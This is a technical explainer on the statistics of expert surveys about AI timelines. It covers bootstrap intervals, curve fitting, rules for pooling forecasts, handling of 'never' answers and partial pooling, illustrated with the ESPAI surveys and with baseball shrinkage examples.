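Researchers also use the bootstrap for probability estimates from small panels. Grace and colleagues cite *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and others, which asked several groups how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median among 88 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) was 0.38%, with a bootstrap interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. Among 15 specialists in existential risk, the median was 4.75%, with an interval of 1.9% to 14%. The specialists' interval spans a factor of about seven, and even that width is approximate because it is based on only 15 people.

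### ESPAI's confidence bands

Adamczewski explains that the 95% bands Grace and colleagues draw around their pooled curves come from the bootstrap. The height of the band in each year shows how far the average probability might be off. The uncertainty in the 50% date is the horizontal distance between the points where the band's upper and lower edges reach 50%. Where the curve is flat, even a thin band can span many years.

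Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower 2023 bands do not mean agreement, which is consistent with the number of answers in the two rounds. Because the 2023 sample was larger, its bands should be about half as wide as those for 2022 even if people disagreed exactly as much in both years. Testing whether researchers had moved closer together would require comparing the spread of their individual answers. A larger sample gives a better estimate of that spread but doesn't reduce it.

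The paper's graph of all 39 tasks also has a horizontal bar through each date, running from the year when the pooled curve reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. Grace and colleagues note that the bars represent the uncertainty participants expressed, "not estimation uncertainty". The bars are therefore not confidence intervals, and the graph does not show the sampling error for any task.

### Is sampling error of secondary importance?

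Adamczewski leaves the bootstrap band out of his own graphs. He considers it "of secondary importance" because ESPAI's samples are large and the average is therefore quite precise, and he worries that casual readers may mistake the band for the range of expert opinion. He points out that a region holding 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

Doubling the number of respondents would make almost no difference to how far anyone should trust the 2023 survey's date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The 837 people who answered in the fixed-years framing gave an average probability of 54.6% that HLMI would arrive within 40 years. With a standard deviation of 35 points, the 95% interval for that average is about 52% to 57%, while the middle 70% of individual answers ran from 10% to 95%. The sampling error in the 2047 date is under 2 years, which is small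 compared with the 17-year gap between the two framings.

His argument is weaker for FAOL, where the interval is about 13 years either way. This is still well below the gap of almost 70 years between FAOL and HLMI, but it makes the last digit of "2116" meaningless. Grace and colleagues compared the dates given by authors from the two original conferences with those given by authors from the four venues added in 2023. The HLMI dates differed by about 0.25 years and the FAOL dates by 6.3 years. Chance alone could easily produce gaps of this size, and the larger gap for FAOL hints at its larger sampling error.

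Each task has only about 250 answers, but most tasks have much earlier dates than HLMI, which reduces the error in years. All but six of the 39 tasks had a 50% date within ten years. If a task's pooled curve reached 50% in exactly ten years and had the same shape as the HLMI curve, compressed from 24 years into 10, it would rise by about 2.4 points a year at its 50% date. With s at 35 points, the 95% interval would be 1.8 years either way. For a task five years off, it would be about 0.9 years either way. The error may be smaller than this for many tasks. In the comparison between conferences, the dates differed by less than 0.6 years for 30 of the 32 tasks that Grace and colleagues checked, although the dates for playing all Atari games differed by 4.5 years.

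Other figures in the paper suggest that errors are larger when only one framing is used. Grace and colleagues give 95% intervals for the change in each task's average 50% date between 2022 and 2023, using the fixed-probabilities answers and leaving out the most extreme ones. The intervals extend to either side of the estimate by 4 years for folding laundry, 7.3 years for proving publishable mathematical theorems and 0.9 years for playing new levels of Angry Birds. They include the error from both rounds, and most of it probably comes from 2022, when each task had only about 40 answers in this framing. If answers were equally spread in both years, the 2023 figures alone would be uncertain by about half as much: 2 years for laundry, 3.6 for theorems and less than half a year for Angry Birds.

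How much an error of one or two years matters depends on what the date is for. Someone who only wants to know whether researchers expect laundry-folding robots within a decade or within a century can ignore it. But the survey's 33 earliest tasks all have their 50% dates within the same ten years, about four months apart on average, so their exact order depends partly on which respondents were assigned which question. In the 2016 round, with perhaps 40 answers per task, sampling error alone would have made a date ten years away uncertain by about 4.5 years in each direction.

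## How fitting and pooling change the date

Two analysts can get different dates from the same answers if they fit different curves to each respondent's three points or combine the curves by different rules. In a survey as large as ESPAI, the choice of curve barely changes the result, but the choice of rule can move some dates by decades. Either choice can matter more in a small panel.

### Fitting a curve to three points

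A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can match two of a respondent's three points exactly but the third only by chance. Anna gave 5, 20 and 50 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% points. A gamma curve through her first two answers reaches 90% after about 53 years, so her answers are easy to fit.

Clara, also invented, is harder to fit. She answers 10, 20 and 200 years, because she expects HLMI fairly soon but thinks it could take centuries if current methods fail. A gamma curve through her 10% and 50% dates reaches 90% after about 35 years and is practically at 100% by 200 years.

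Analysts choose between possible curves with a loss function, a formula that measures how badly a curve misses the points. ESPAI's analysts used squared error. They squared the gap between the respondent's probability and the curve's at each of the three points, then added the squares. Clara's curve is at 100% where she said 90%, so the gap is 0.1 and its square is only 0.01. Any gamma curve that came much closer to her third answer would miss the other two by more, so squared error is lowest for a curve that fits those two and misses the third.

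Adamczewski found real cases like Clara's in the 2023 data. The typical fit was acceptable, but by his informal estimate more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst ones, the curve passed exactly through two points but far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years (odds of 9 to 1), but the fitted curve gave it 99.98% (several thousand to 1).

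He recommends log loss instead. For each point it is

log loss = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

where p is the respondent's probability and q the curve's. Squared error treats a curve at 99.98% instead of 90% as about equally bad as one at 60% instead of 50%. With log loss, measured from the score of a perfect match, the miss near 100% is about 26 times as costly as the one in the middle. The analyst therefore ends up with a curve that misses all three points a little.

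Another remedy is to fit a curve flexible enough to pass through all three points. Adamczewski did this with interpolated curves of his own design. Their mathematics is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves for ESPAI so that others can check the results.

Neither remedy changed the pooled curve much. He also tried other standard families, such as the Weibull distribution, with the same result. He suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, but says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small.

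Part of the reason may be that ESPAI averages probabilities rather than dates. Someone who gives the median answer to each fixed-years question about FAOL would say 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Gamma, Weibull and lognormal curves can all match the last two answers exactly and stay below 1% at 10 years. Their 50% dates are about 160, 140 and 230 years away, so the choice of curve moves this person's date by up to 90 years. But in 2110, about when the pooled FAOL curve reaches 50%, the three curves give probabilities of 24%, 25% and 21%, so swapping one for another would barely affect the average. Taking the median of the panel members' fitted 50% dates would not dampen the effect of curve choice in this way.

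### Would this hold with 25 respondents?

Adamczewski's comparison suggests that fitting errors are small on average. The number of respondents doesn't change that average, but it does affect how well the errors of individual fits cancel out.

Suppose that switching from gamma to interpolated curves typically changes a respondent's probability for a given year by 10 points, up for some and down for others, averaging zero. The pooled probability would then typically change by 0.2 points with 1,714 respondents and by 2 points with 25. A 2-point change would move the 50% date by two years if the pooled curve rises by 1 point a year.

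A single bad fit can cause much of this. Clara's gamma curve reaches a probability of about 99% at 50 years, while a curve through all three of her answers would reach about 60%. In a panel of 25, that difference shifts the pooled probability by about 1.6 percentage points.

These shifts are still smaller than the sampling error. With 25 respondents whose probabilities have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the standard error of the average is 7 points, and a better curve won't reduce it. An analyst can easily check 25 fitted curves one by one and refit the few that fit badly, which would be impractical with 1,714. If everyone answered in the same framing, the analyst may not need curves, since the raw answers give a median year for each probability or a mean probability for each year.

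### Four ways to combine the curves

Vertical pooling combines the respondents' probabilities for a given year, while horizontal pooling combines the years at which they reach a given probability. The names refer to directions on a graph with years along the bottom. Either method can use a mean or a median.

ESPAI's analysts average the respondents' probabilities. This limits each respondent's influence equally, because every probability must be between 0% and 100%. In a panel of ten, no single respondent can move the pooled probability by more than 10 percentage points.

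The mean of years has no such limit, so a few "never" answers recorded as huge numbers can ruin it, as they did with ESPAI's raw answers. Capping the answers doesn't solve the problem. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000, and the mean year for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2183, while the median was 2075. In their group of 26 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, one person picking 5000 instead of the group's median of 2093 would add 112 years to the mean.

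Forecasts can be pooled by taking the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Adamczewski found that both methods gave the same curve and guessed that this was a theorem, but had no proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the two are equivalent under certain conditions. When the number of respondents is odd and every curve keeps rising, a median probability of at least 30% for 2050 means that more than half the respondents give 2050 at least 30%. They all reach 30% by 2050, so the median of the 30% dates is 2050 or earlier. The argument also works in reverse. With an even number of respondents, the median is halfway between the two middle answers, and the two methods can give slightly different results.

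The fourth rule is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% is 1 to 9. To pool n respondents, the analyst multiplies their odds, takes the nth root of the product and converts the result back into a probability. For two respondents who say 1% and 10%, the pooled probability is about 3.2%, while the mean of probabilities is 5.5%. If the 1% becomes 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%, but the mean of probabilities falls only to 5.05%.

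That sensitivity is useful if the respondent who answered 0.1% has strong evidence, because a rule that hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 1% would discard that information. If the respondent is merely overconfident, such a rule limits the damage. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, uses the same example of 1% and 10% to argue for the plain average when one has no idea which expert to trust. The plain average makes sense in that case because, if each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, the chance of the event is halfway between their answers.

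Pooling by multiplying odds is hardly workable for ESPAI. A probability of 0% means odds of zero, so a single respondent who gives 0% sets the pooled probability to 0%, whatever the others answer. A single 100% likewise sets it to 100%, and if one person gives 0% and another 100%, the result is undefined. In the FAOL question, at least half of those in the fixed-years framing gave 0% for the first ten years. Many fitted curves also come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer stores them as exactly 0% or 100%.

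Adamczewski tried replacing the extreme answers with milder ones, using several cutoffs, and found that the cutoff greatly affects the results. When he treated everything below roughly 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%, the geometric mean of odds came out close to ESPAI's usual mean of probabilities. He considers that cutoff extreme, since half of the respondents had been asked for their 10% and 90% dates.

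It is also unclear whether people who type 0% or 100% mean it literally. A commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about Adamczewski's results, suggests that 0% may stand for a very small chance. The commenter thinks it would be strange to type 100% to mean something like 90%, and attributes answers of 100% to overconfidence.

The rule is more practical for small sets of forecasts with no such answers. Atkinson, who was updating a literature review of AI timelines for the research group Epoch, fitted gamma curves to individual forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and pooled them by the geometric mean of odds. The pooled curve reached 10% in 2024, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2104, which Atkinson described as similar to the forecasts' original aggregate.

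### Ten respondents, then nine

To see how the rules differ, suppose ten respondents have 50% dates that are 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60 and 500 years away. For nine of them, the 10% date is a third as far away as the 50% date, and the 90% date is three times as far away. The person who says 20 years, for example, has a 10% date about 7 years away and a 90% date 60 years away. The respondent who says 5 years is much more confident, with a 10% date 4.2 years away and a 90% date 6 years away.

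The nine unsure respondents' answers fit odds of (t/m)² that the milestone arrives within t years, where m is the number of years to the person's 50% date. The confident respondent's answers fit odds of (t/5)¹². The table shows the pooled 50% date in years from the survey.

| Pooling rule | All ten | Without the confident respondent | Without the 500-year respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 21.4 | 25.4 | 18.0 |
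| Median of probabilities | 22.4 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| Mean of years | 71.3 | 78.7 | 23.7 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 14.7 | 30.3 | 11.5 |

Removing the confident respondent more than doubles the date from the geometric mean of odds. With these formulas, that date is a weighted average of the 50% dates on a logarithmic scale, with the exponents as weights. The confident respondent's exponent of 12 carries as much weight as those of six other respondents combined. If that respondent had still named 5 years but been as unsure as everyone else, the date from the geometric mean of odds would have been 25.3 years instead of 14.7. The date from the mean of probabilities would have changed by less than half a year.

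One respondent's answer of 500 raises the mean number of years from 24 to 71, which is higher than any of the other nine answers.

Leaving out one person whose view is at the end of the range moves the date by about 2 to 4 years, whether the answers are pooled by the mean of probabilities or the median. Some change is inevitable, and a shift of this size is unremarkable for a panel of ten.

Removing one respondent can change the 90% date much more under the mean than under the median. The mean of probabilities reaches 90% after about 215 years with all ten respondents, but after 79 years without the one who says 500. The median's 90% date moves from 68 years to 60. The mean can reach 90% only once nearly everyone is close to certain, so in a small panel the most sceptical one or two people effectively determine that date. A panel of ten that pools by the mean should give little weight to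 its 90% date.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Outside AI forecasting, researchers consider horizontal averaging a serious option. They usually call it averaging quantiles, because the answers may be growth rates or temperatures instead of years. If one economist is certain that growth will be 1% and another is certain it will be 3%, averaging their probabilities gives an even chance of 1% or 3%, while averaging their quantiles gives a certain 2%, which neither believes. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the same contrast with two bell curves. Averaging their probabilities produces two humps, and averaging their quantiles produces a single bell between them.

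The best-known comparison is *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013). They prove that both methods give distributions with the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives the narrower one. They also tested both methods on forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel of economists. Averaging quantiles did better, whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites a later study by Busetti in which averaging quantiles also did better when the individual forecasts had large biases.

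Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, objects that the narrower distribution produced by averaging quantiles is often too narrow. In 28 of 49 studies of expert judgement, he could reject at the 5% level the hypothesis that the averaged quantiles were statistically accurate. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that averaging probabilities instead produces a distribution that is too wide if every expert's own uncertainty is about right. It proposes averaging at an angle between the vertical (averaging probabilities) and the horizontal (averaging quantiles).

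This evidence doesn't transfer easily to AI milestones. Growth and inflation stay within a few percentage points most of the time, so no economist's answer is thousands of times larger than another's. Dates for FAOL range from a few years away to never, so a plain average of years fails regardless of how narrow a distribution it gives. The median avoids that problem and tends to give a narrower distribution than the mean. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds the median better calibrated than the mean when experts are independent and individually well calibrated, but nobody has shown that AI researchers meet either condition.

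Theoretical results can also be hard to use. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, look for the pooling rule with the best worst-case performance compared with a forecaster who has all the experts' information and knows how each expert's information relates to the others'. If n experts report medians, the best rule gives their average a weight of 1/n, or 4% with 25 experts, and gives the rest to the midpoint of the possible range. The result applies only to outcomes with a known minimum and maximum, so it doesn't cover a milestone that may never arrive, which has no latest possible date.

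### What changed in the 2024 reanalysis

Adamczewski's preferred analysis of the 2023 round differs from the published one in three ways that affect the numbers. He merges the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, fits interpolated curves, and pools by the median. The table compares his dates with those he calculated by the earlier method.

| Milestone and method | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
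|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, interpolated curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date is 26 years later than the one for HLMI, and nearly all of that difference comes from adding the FAOL answers. When Adamczewski applied his method to the two questions separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the published ones. A rough calculation also supports this. Averaging the two earlier curves, with straight lines drawn between their known points, gives a 50% date of around 2080 without any change in the curves or the pooling rule.

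The other two dates depend heavily on pooling by the median, which makes the 20% date later and the 80% date earlier. The same simple average of the earlier curves reaches 20% in about 2036, 12 years before Adamczewski's date. It is only at 65% in 2110, so its 80% date would be much later than his 2103.

The median starts below the mean and ends above it because it follows the respondents in the middle, while a minority with very different views can shift the mean. Most respondents give FAOL a very low probability of arriving by 2040, but a minority give it a high one, which pulls the mean up. A majority are nearly certain that FAOL will have arrived by 2500, but the remaining sceptics hold the mean down.

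The narrower range does not mean that the date is better known. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same answer whether the forecasts are combined vertically or horizontally. He merged the two questions because separate results let readers pick the one they like. Of the seven articles he found that cited either figure, six gave only the one for HLMI.

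In a small panel, the median can be less stable than the mean. It is less affected by extreme answers, but it can jump when the panel splits into two camps. Opinions on FAOL by 2100 are close to such a split, with clusters near 0% and 100%. If 13 people in a panel of 25 say 5% and 12 say 95%, the median is 5%. If one person then switches from 5% to 95%, the median becomes 95%, while the mean only rises from 48% to 52%.

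### "Never" and conditional dates

Some respondents think a milestone will never be reached, and how analysts treat their answers can matter as much as the choice of pooling rule. If the 500-year respondent in the panel of ten had said "never", the 50% dates from the mean of probabilities and the median would have changed by no more than a tenth of a year. The mean of years would have become infinite, and the geometric mean of odds would have been 0% at every date. The mean of probabilities would also have had no 90% date, because when one person in ten stays at 0%, the pooled curve can approach 90% but never reach it.

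Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a box marked "never" and left these answers out of their averages. Two of the 170 respondents ticked it for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, seven for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance. Leaving out seven people hardly changes a median, but counting the 28 as the latest answers would move the median for a 90% chance from the 50th to about the 60th percentile of the other 142 answers. If the published medians also left out the "never" answers, and everyone else gave a year, then the published date of 2075 is too early as a summary of all 170 people.

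Older polls show how many respondents can answer "never". At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In the results Müller and Bostrom obtained, 50 of the 123 respondents chose "never" and 23 expected it within 50 years. Those 23 were 19% of all respondents, but 32% of those who did not choose "never".

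A cleaner method is to ask separately how likely the milestone is to arrive at all and when it will arrive if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of this kind from April and May 2026. The Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

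The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if the panel comes to agree before 2100, and the experts gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. By the same arithmetic, it is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%, which is around 2057 on a straight line between the reported years. Giving 2050 without the condition makes the 50% date about seven years too early.

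Even the 40% is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three panelists give AGI before 2100 a 50%, 80% and 90% chance, and their conditional probabilities for 2050 are 10%, 50% and 90%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But if the conditional probabilities are 50%, 10% and 90%, respectively, the panelists' overall probabilities for 2050 are 25%, 8% and 81%, with a median of 25%. Some other pairings give medians of 40% or 45%.

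An analyst with the individual answers can avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two numbers before pooling. Readers who have only the published medians cannot do this, so they cannot be much more precise than "roughly 40%".

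## Estimating a milestone that few people were asked about

When only eight people have estimated when a milestone will be reached, the median of their answers is unreliable, and a better way of fitting or combining their curves won't fix that. Answers about other milestones can help. Suppose the eight people's median date for a 50% chance of some task is 20 years away, while the medians for the other tasks in the survey are around 8 years. The task may really be harder than most, or the survey software may have picked eight sceptics by chance. A sensible estimate would lie between 8 and 20 years, and would move closer to 20 if more people gave the same answers.

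With partial pooling, the analyst estimates each milestone's date from the answers about that milestone and the answers about all milestones together, relying more on the combined answers when the milestone has few of its own. ESPAI's analysts have so far used either no pooling or complete pooling. Grace and colleagues computed each task's date from the answers to that task alone, while Adamczewski merged HLMI and FAOL into a single milestone.

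### The formula

Partial pooling assumes that each milestone has a true median, which the survey would find if every author answered, and that these true medians vary around a common mean with variance T, measured in log-years. The observed median also contains sampling error, whose variance V/n is the square of the median's standard error, so V is about 1.42 if the answers have a standard deviation of 0.95 log-years, as assumed earlier for HLMI.

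The estimate, in log-years, is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (the milestone's own median) + (1 − w) × (common mean)

w = T/(T + V/n)

Sampling error in the milestone's own median adds w² × V/n to the expected squared error. Using the common mean adds (1 − w)² × T, because the true median usually differs from that mean. The formula for w minimizes the sum of these two terms.

With T at 0.25, about two-thirds of milestones have true medians between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical median. If the typical median is 8 years, that range is 5 to 13 years. The table shows the estimates for a milestone whose own answers have a median of 20 years.

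| n | V/n | Weight on the milestone's own answers | Estimate in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.178 | 0.58 | 13.7 |
| 25 | 0.057 | 0.81 | 16.9 |
| 250 | 0.006 | 0.98 | 19.6 |

For n = 8, the natural logarithm of 8 is 2.08 and that of 20 is 3.00. The estimate lies 58% of the way from the lower number to the higher one, at about 2.615 log-years, or 13.7 years. Its 95% interval runs from about 7 to 26 years, compared with 9 to 46 years for the eight answers alone. (The narrower interval treats T and the common mean as known. In practice they are uncertain too, so it should be somewhat wider.)

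Using the common mean improves an estimate as much as V/T extra answers would, whatever n is. Here V/T is 5.7. This is a large gain for a milestone with 8 answers, as if almost 14 people had answered, but it is negligible for one with 250.

Most ESPAI tasks in 2023 had about 125 answers in each framing, which gives a weight of 0.96, so partial pooling would have changed their dates very little. It would help more with the earlier surveys. In 2016, each task had about 20 answers in each framing, which gives a weight of 0.78. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors mainly in 2019, had an average of 36.5 forecasts per milestone across both framings. Partial pooling could also help with subgroups of a large survey. For example, a tenth of the 2023 respondents would include only about 25 people per task.

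### Where T and the common mean come from

The analyst estimates T from the same survey. The observed medians vary because the milestones really differ and because of sampling error, so subtracting the variance due to sampling error from the total variance leaves T. If 39 tasks have 20 answers each and the variance of their observed medians is 0.32, sampling error accounts for 1.42/20, or 0.07, and T is 0.25. The common mean is the average of the observed medians, with more weight on those that have more answers.

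This works poorly with few milestones. A variance calculated from four or five medians is very rough, and sometimes it is smaller than sampling error alone should produce. The estimate of T is then zero, and every milestone gets the same date. An analyst should conclude from this that the survey is too small to tell the milestones apart, not that they are all equally far away.

The T of 0.25 used here is only an illustration, and it is probably too low for ESPAI's tasks. Grace and colleagues list six tasks with 50% dates more than ten years away, at 12, 12, 17, 19, 22 and 27 years. If the dates of all 39 tasks followed a bell curve in log-years with T at 0.25, and six of them lay beyond ten years, the latest would typically be about 18 years away. With T at 0.6, it would be about 24 years away, which is closer to the 27 years in the survey. Raising T to 0.6 would increase the weight for eight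 answers from 0.58 to 0.77. The comparison is rough because the survey's dates come from pooled curves rather than medians.

### Evidence from baseball and El Salvador

Statisticians call this kind of estimate shrinkage because it pulls the separate results towards their common mean. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) tested it on baseball, using the batting averages (hits divided by official attempts) of 18 players after their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The formula gave each player's own record a weight of 0.21 and the average of all 18 players the remaining 0.79. The total squared error was 5.01, compared with 17.56 for predictions that used each player's own record alone. The shrunken prediction was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

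The reduction in total error doesn't depend on the true values following a bell curve. Efron and Morris (1977) explain that with three or more players, the method can be expected to do better whatever their true abilities are. When the analyst estimates the common mean from the same data, the proof requires at least four quantities. It also assumes normally distributed errors of known size, an assumption that medians of eight answers only roughly satisfy. If the true values are far apart, the guaranteed improvement may be tiny.

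The baseball players all had the same number of attempts, but Efron and Morris also applied the method to data with unequal sample sizes, which is closer to the problem with milestones. They used blood samples from 5,171 people to estimate how common the infection toxoplasmosis was in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above what its age distribution would predict, but its standard error was very large, so its estimate shrank to 3.5% above. The next city was 21% above with a small standard error, so its estimate shrank only to 19% and moved ahead of the first city's. Likewise, a milestone with an extreme date based on eight answers can drop behind a less extreme one based on 250.

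### Telling an optimist from an early task

The calculation so far doesn't account for who answered. Each ESPAI respondent dates four tasks, so when only eight people dated a task, each of them also dated three others. If their dates for those were also unusually early, the task's early date may be due more to who answered than to the task itself.

A model can include both:

log of the answer = common mean + task effect + respondent effect + remainder

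The task effect is how much later or earlier researchers in general expect this task to be achieved than the average task. The respondent effect is how much later or earlier this person dates tasks in general than the average respondent does. The remainder is everything else, such as a roboticist's particular view of laundry.

Suppose eight people estimate when AI will be able to do a task, and their typical answer is 10 years. On their other tasks, they gave dates 30% sooner than other respondents did for the same tasks. Dividing 10 years by 0.7 to adjust for this optimism would give 14.3 years, but that overcorrects, because three answers are a poor measure of anyone's optimism and part of the 30% is chance.

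The model therefore also shrinks the respondent effects. If R is the variance of the respondent effects and E the variance of the remainder, three other answers get a weight of R/(R + E/3). With R at 0.3 and E at 0.6, which add up to roughly the square of the 0.95 standard deviation, the weight is 0.6 and the corrected date is 12.4 years. The analyst can then pull this date towards the common mean, as before.

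Corrections of this size matter only when n is small. With R at 0.3, the average optimism of eight randomly chosen people typically shifts a task's date by about 20%, compared with about 3.5% for 250 people.

How much the correction helps depends on whether general optimism exists. With the values above, adjusting for respondents makes 8 answers about as precise as 10 unadjusted ones. If R were 0.6 and E 0.3, the 8 answers would be about as precise as 19. If R were close to zero, knowing a person's other answers would not help.

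The evidence on R is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between respondents' forecasts for human-level machine intelligence and their forecasts for the narrower milestones. This suggests that the two are at most weakly related, although with so few forecasts per milestone the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found more consistency. They surveyed people at three conferences in 2018 about five scenarios, in which AI systems can do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that humans are paid to do. People at a conference on human-level AI gave more optimistic timelines for all the scenarios than people at the two general conferences. But the scenarios overlap heavily, so anyone who expects 90% soon will probably expect 99% fairly soon too. Forecasts for milestones as different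 as folding laundry and proving theorems may be less closely correlated.

### The data this needs

To fit the model, the analyst needs every individual answer, not just the published medians, with a code showing which answers came from the same person. Most people must have dated at least two tasks, and the sets of tasks that different people dated must overlap. If the eight people who dated one task dated nothing else, the analyst cannot tell from the data whether they are optimists.

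Splitting a long questionnaire among respondents has roots in educational testing, where it is called matrix sampling. *Split Questionnaire Design Literature Review* (Cooney, Creel and colleagues, 2020) credits Raghunathan and Grizzle with demonstrating its advantages for surveys in two simulation studies in 1995. Their design divides the questionnaire into components with roughly equal numbers of questions, according to *A Split Questionnaire Survey Design applied to German* (2016).

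Raghunathan and Grizzle's design also restricts which combinations of questions people can get. According to *Other applications*, part of a textbook on missing data, these restrictions allow the analyst to use multiple imputation. The analyst fills in the answer to each unasked question several times with plausible values, predicted from the person's other answers, and combines the results. Predicting one answer from another requires people who answered both questions, or an assumption about how the two answers are related.

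In ESPAI, too few people date any particular pair of tasks (about 22 in 2023) to estimate a separate correlation for each pair. A single respondent effect avoids this problem by assuming that each respondent's general optimism is the same across all tasks, so all 741 pairs contribute to one estimate of R.

Without a separate term for framing, the model would count the effect of the fixed-years framing as pessimism among the half of respondents who received it. Answers of "never" also cause problems. Even on a log scale, 100,000,000 years is 16 standard deviations above 20 years, enough to distort the task effect, the respondent effect and the variances. The analyst could treat such an answer as "later than 500 years", say, without giving it an exact value. Zero has no logarithm, so answers of zero years need a similar rule.

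Adamczewski published his source data and code with his reanalysis of the 2023 round, and anyone who wants to try such a model could start from them.

### Redrawing whole respondents

If a respondent's optimism affects all four of their answers, those answers are not independent evidence. A bootstrap that resamples individual answers ignores this and treats the four as if they came from different people. It might draw one of them three times and leave out the rest.

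Suppose 100 people each date four tasks, with R at 0.3 and E at 0.6. The variance of the overall mean is 0.3/100 + 0.6/400, or 0.0045. Redrawing the 400 answers individually would give 0.9/400, or 0.00225, because it treats them as coming from 400 people. The confidence interval would then be about 29% too narrow. The analyst should instead redraw whole respondents, keeping all of each person's answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes doing this for the 2016 round of ESPAI, with 10,000 redraws, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for their survey.

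For one task analysed alone, the choice makes almost no difference, since each person dated it only once. It matters for partial pooling because the estimates of the common mean, T and the respondent effects all use several answers from the same people. Each redraw should repeat the whole calculation, including the estimate of T. If a redraw includes the same person twice, the copies need different codes. Otherwise the model will treat them as one person with eight answers and overstate the precision of its estimate of that person's optimism.

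### Has anyone done this for AI timelines?

Researchers have long used models with several levels of variation to study expert judgement. Lipscomb, Parmigiani and Hasselblad (1998), in *Combining Expert Judgment by Hierarchical Modeling*, used them to combine experts' views on how many physicians a US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centre needs for its daily workload. Their model allowed for the part of the disagreement that came from the experts' experience at different centres. They described using such models to combine expert judgement as new. Albert, Donnet and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation*, separated variation between experts from variation within each expert's answers. One of their examples was the time PhD students take to submit a thesis, which they modelled with a log-normal distribution, the same shape assumed here for years until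 a milestone.

A search found no published analysis that applies partial pooling to a survey of AI timelines. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came closest. Using 164 complete responses, they regressed the logarithm of each person's 50% date on occupation, region, conference and gender. However, they fitted a separate model for each scenario, so the answers about one scenario did not improve the estimates for another. They also had less need to share information across scenarios than a survey that splits its questions among respondents, because every respondent had dated all five.

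### Which milestones belong together?

Pulling a milestone's estimate towards those of other milestones makes sense only if the milestones are comparable. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a textbook chapter that returns to the baseball players, sums up this problem as "Which others?"

Its main example is Roberto Clemente, who had been one of the best hitters in baseball for years. In Efron and Morris's data he hit .400 in his first 45 attempts and .346 afterwards, but shrinkage predicted .290. The textbook chapter repeats the exercise with 1,000 simulated seasons of 90 attempts each, and the shrunken estimate was too low for Clemente in every one. Shrinkage reduced the total error across all players, but increased the error for the two best and the two worst.

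The same could easily happen to a difficult milestone. Respondents in 2023 estimated that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Suppose only eight people had answered, with the same result, and the common mean of the tasks was 6 years. With T at 0.25, the estimate would be 12.8 years, nine years too early because of the pull toward the common mean.

Using a separate mean for each kind of task could reduce this error. Three other research tasks in the survey also have late dates: replicating a machine-learning paper (12 years), writing one (19) and solving a long-standing mathematical problem (27). Their mean in log-years corresponds to about 18 years. Pulling the estimate for theorems towards this mean would give about 20 years.

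This example makes the method look better than it is, because the group was chosen after looking at the dates. An analyst who had grouped all the mathematics tasks in advance would have included the Putnam competition, which respondents expected within ten years. Analysts should therefore group tasks by content, such as robotics, mathematics and games, before seeing the answers. The mean of a small group is also unreliable. With five tasks in a group and T at 0.25, it would typically be off by about 25%, even with unlimited answers to each task. One solution is to pull each group's mean towards the overall mean with the same formula, then pull each task's estimate towards its group's mean.

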